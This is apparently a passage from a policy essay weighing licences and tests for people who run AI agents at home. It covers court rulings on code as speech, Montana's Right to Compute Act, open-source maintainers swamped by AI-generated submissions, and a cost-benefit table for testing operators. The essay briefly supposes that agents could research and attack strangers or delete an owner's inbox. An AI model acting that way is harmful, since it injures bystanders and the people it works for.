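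Federal appeals courts have held that computer code can also count as speech, in Junger v. Daley (2000), about encryption software, and in Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), about a program that unlocked DVDs. But the Corley court still upheld an order against posting the program, because the order addressed what the program did rather than what it expressed. The status of model weights is less settled. Developers can argue that publishing weights shares knowledge, while a government can reply that nobody can read billions of numbers as a message. Courts would have to decide this if a government banned publishing weights.

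Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, stopping speech before it happens instead of penalising it afterwards. In 1999 a federal appeals panel found that licensing rules for exporting encryption code were a prior restraint, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. A licensing scheme that affects speech needs clear standards and prompt decisions that applicants can challenge in court. A test with public questions and a fixed pass mark would set a clearer standard than a board's judgement of whether someone was responsible enough to run an agent.

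Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 also limits oversight by protecting people's ability to own and use computing resources for lawful purposes. The state may restrict this only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, which is about the strictest test in US law. The act's examples include preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and dealing with nuisances from data centres. The act requires a risk management policy where AI controls critical infrastructure.

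A Montana law requiring a licence from everyone who runs a model at home would probably fail that test, because liability and narrower rules would restrict people less. The act does not protect hacking, because hacking is not a lawful purpose, and it does not bind websites or the federal government. ALEC, which writes model laws for mostly conservative state legislators, adopted its own version in 2025, and legislators in New Hampshire and Ohio proposed similar measures.

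### People deterred by a lack of rules

Supporters of oversight can point out that a lack of rules also deters people from lawful activity. In January 2026 the makers of tldraw, a drawing tool, began automatically closing code contributions from outsiders. The same month, the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws. Both blamed poor AI-generated submissions. People using ordinary AI tools probably sent many of these, so agents run at home are only part of the problem. But newcomers who write careful code by hand still lose their chance to contribute.

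Harassment also silences people. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey of 4,248 US adults, 27% said they had decided not to post something online after seeing others harassed, and 13% said they had stopped using a service for that reason. These figures are self-reported and mostly concern human harassers, so they aren't directly comparable with Penney's traffic figures, but they do show that fear of other users can suppress speech on a large scale. If agents make it easy to research and attack strangers, as Scott Shambaugh fears, more people may decide that volunteering in public isn't worth the risk.

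This is a good argument for rules about how agents treat strangers. It does little to justify registering or testing people whose agents only read public pages or organise their owners' files, because those agents do not drive anyone away.

### What a test for everyone would have to prevent

Suppose 500,000 people run agents at home, and a law requires each to spend two hours on a test every two years. That takes a million hours. If an hour of their time is worth $25, the cost is $25 million, not counting fees or the examiners' time.

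The test breaks even when the number of incidents it prevents, multiplied by the average harm, equals $25 million. In the last column, the test is assumed to prevent one in five incidents.

| Average harm per incident | Incidents the test must prevent in two years | Incidents that would have to occur without it |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 250,000 | 1,250,000 |
| $1,000 | 25,000 | 125,000 |
| $10,000 | 2,500 | 12,500 |
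| $1 million | 25 | 125 |

An attack that takes up 40 hours of a volunteer's time does about $1,000 of harm at the same hourly rate, not counting damage to their reputation. The test would be worthwhile only if one in four operators caused such an incident every two years. The public record doesn't suggest that harm is that common, although many small incidents go unreported.

The cost would be higher if the test made some operators give up their agents. If 5% gave up an agent worth $200 a year to them, they would lose $10 million over two years, raising the total to about $35 million. If half of the operators ignored the law, the time spent on the test would halve, but the benefit would probably fall by more than half, because careful people are more likely to take the test.

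The calculation would change if the test could prevent a single disaster costing $25 million. But harm on that scale seems more likely to come from deliberate misuse, and someone planning a crime can pass a test on permission settings or skip it.

Testing only the 5% of operators whose agents spend the most or contact the most strangers would take 50,000 hours and cost $1.25 million. The testing would need to prevent 1,250 incidents of $1,000 each to cover its cost. That is still a lot, but these operators probably cause more than 5% of the harm.

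Even default settings can take a lot of time. The daily check needed to renew a 24-hour timer would take all 500,000 operators a total of about 3 million hours a year, six times as long as the test. Operators would get more from the check than from the test, because it can also catch mistakes that would harm them, such as a deleted inbox. If the check applied only to the one operator in ten whose agent can spend money or contact strangers unattended, it would take 300,000 hours a year, less than the test.
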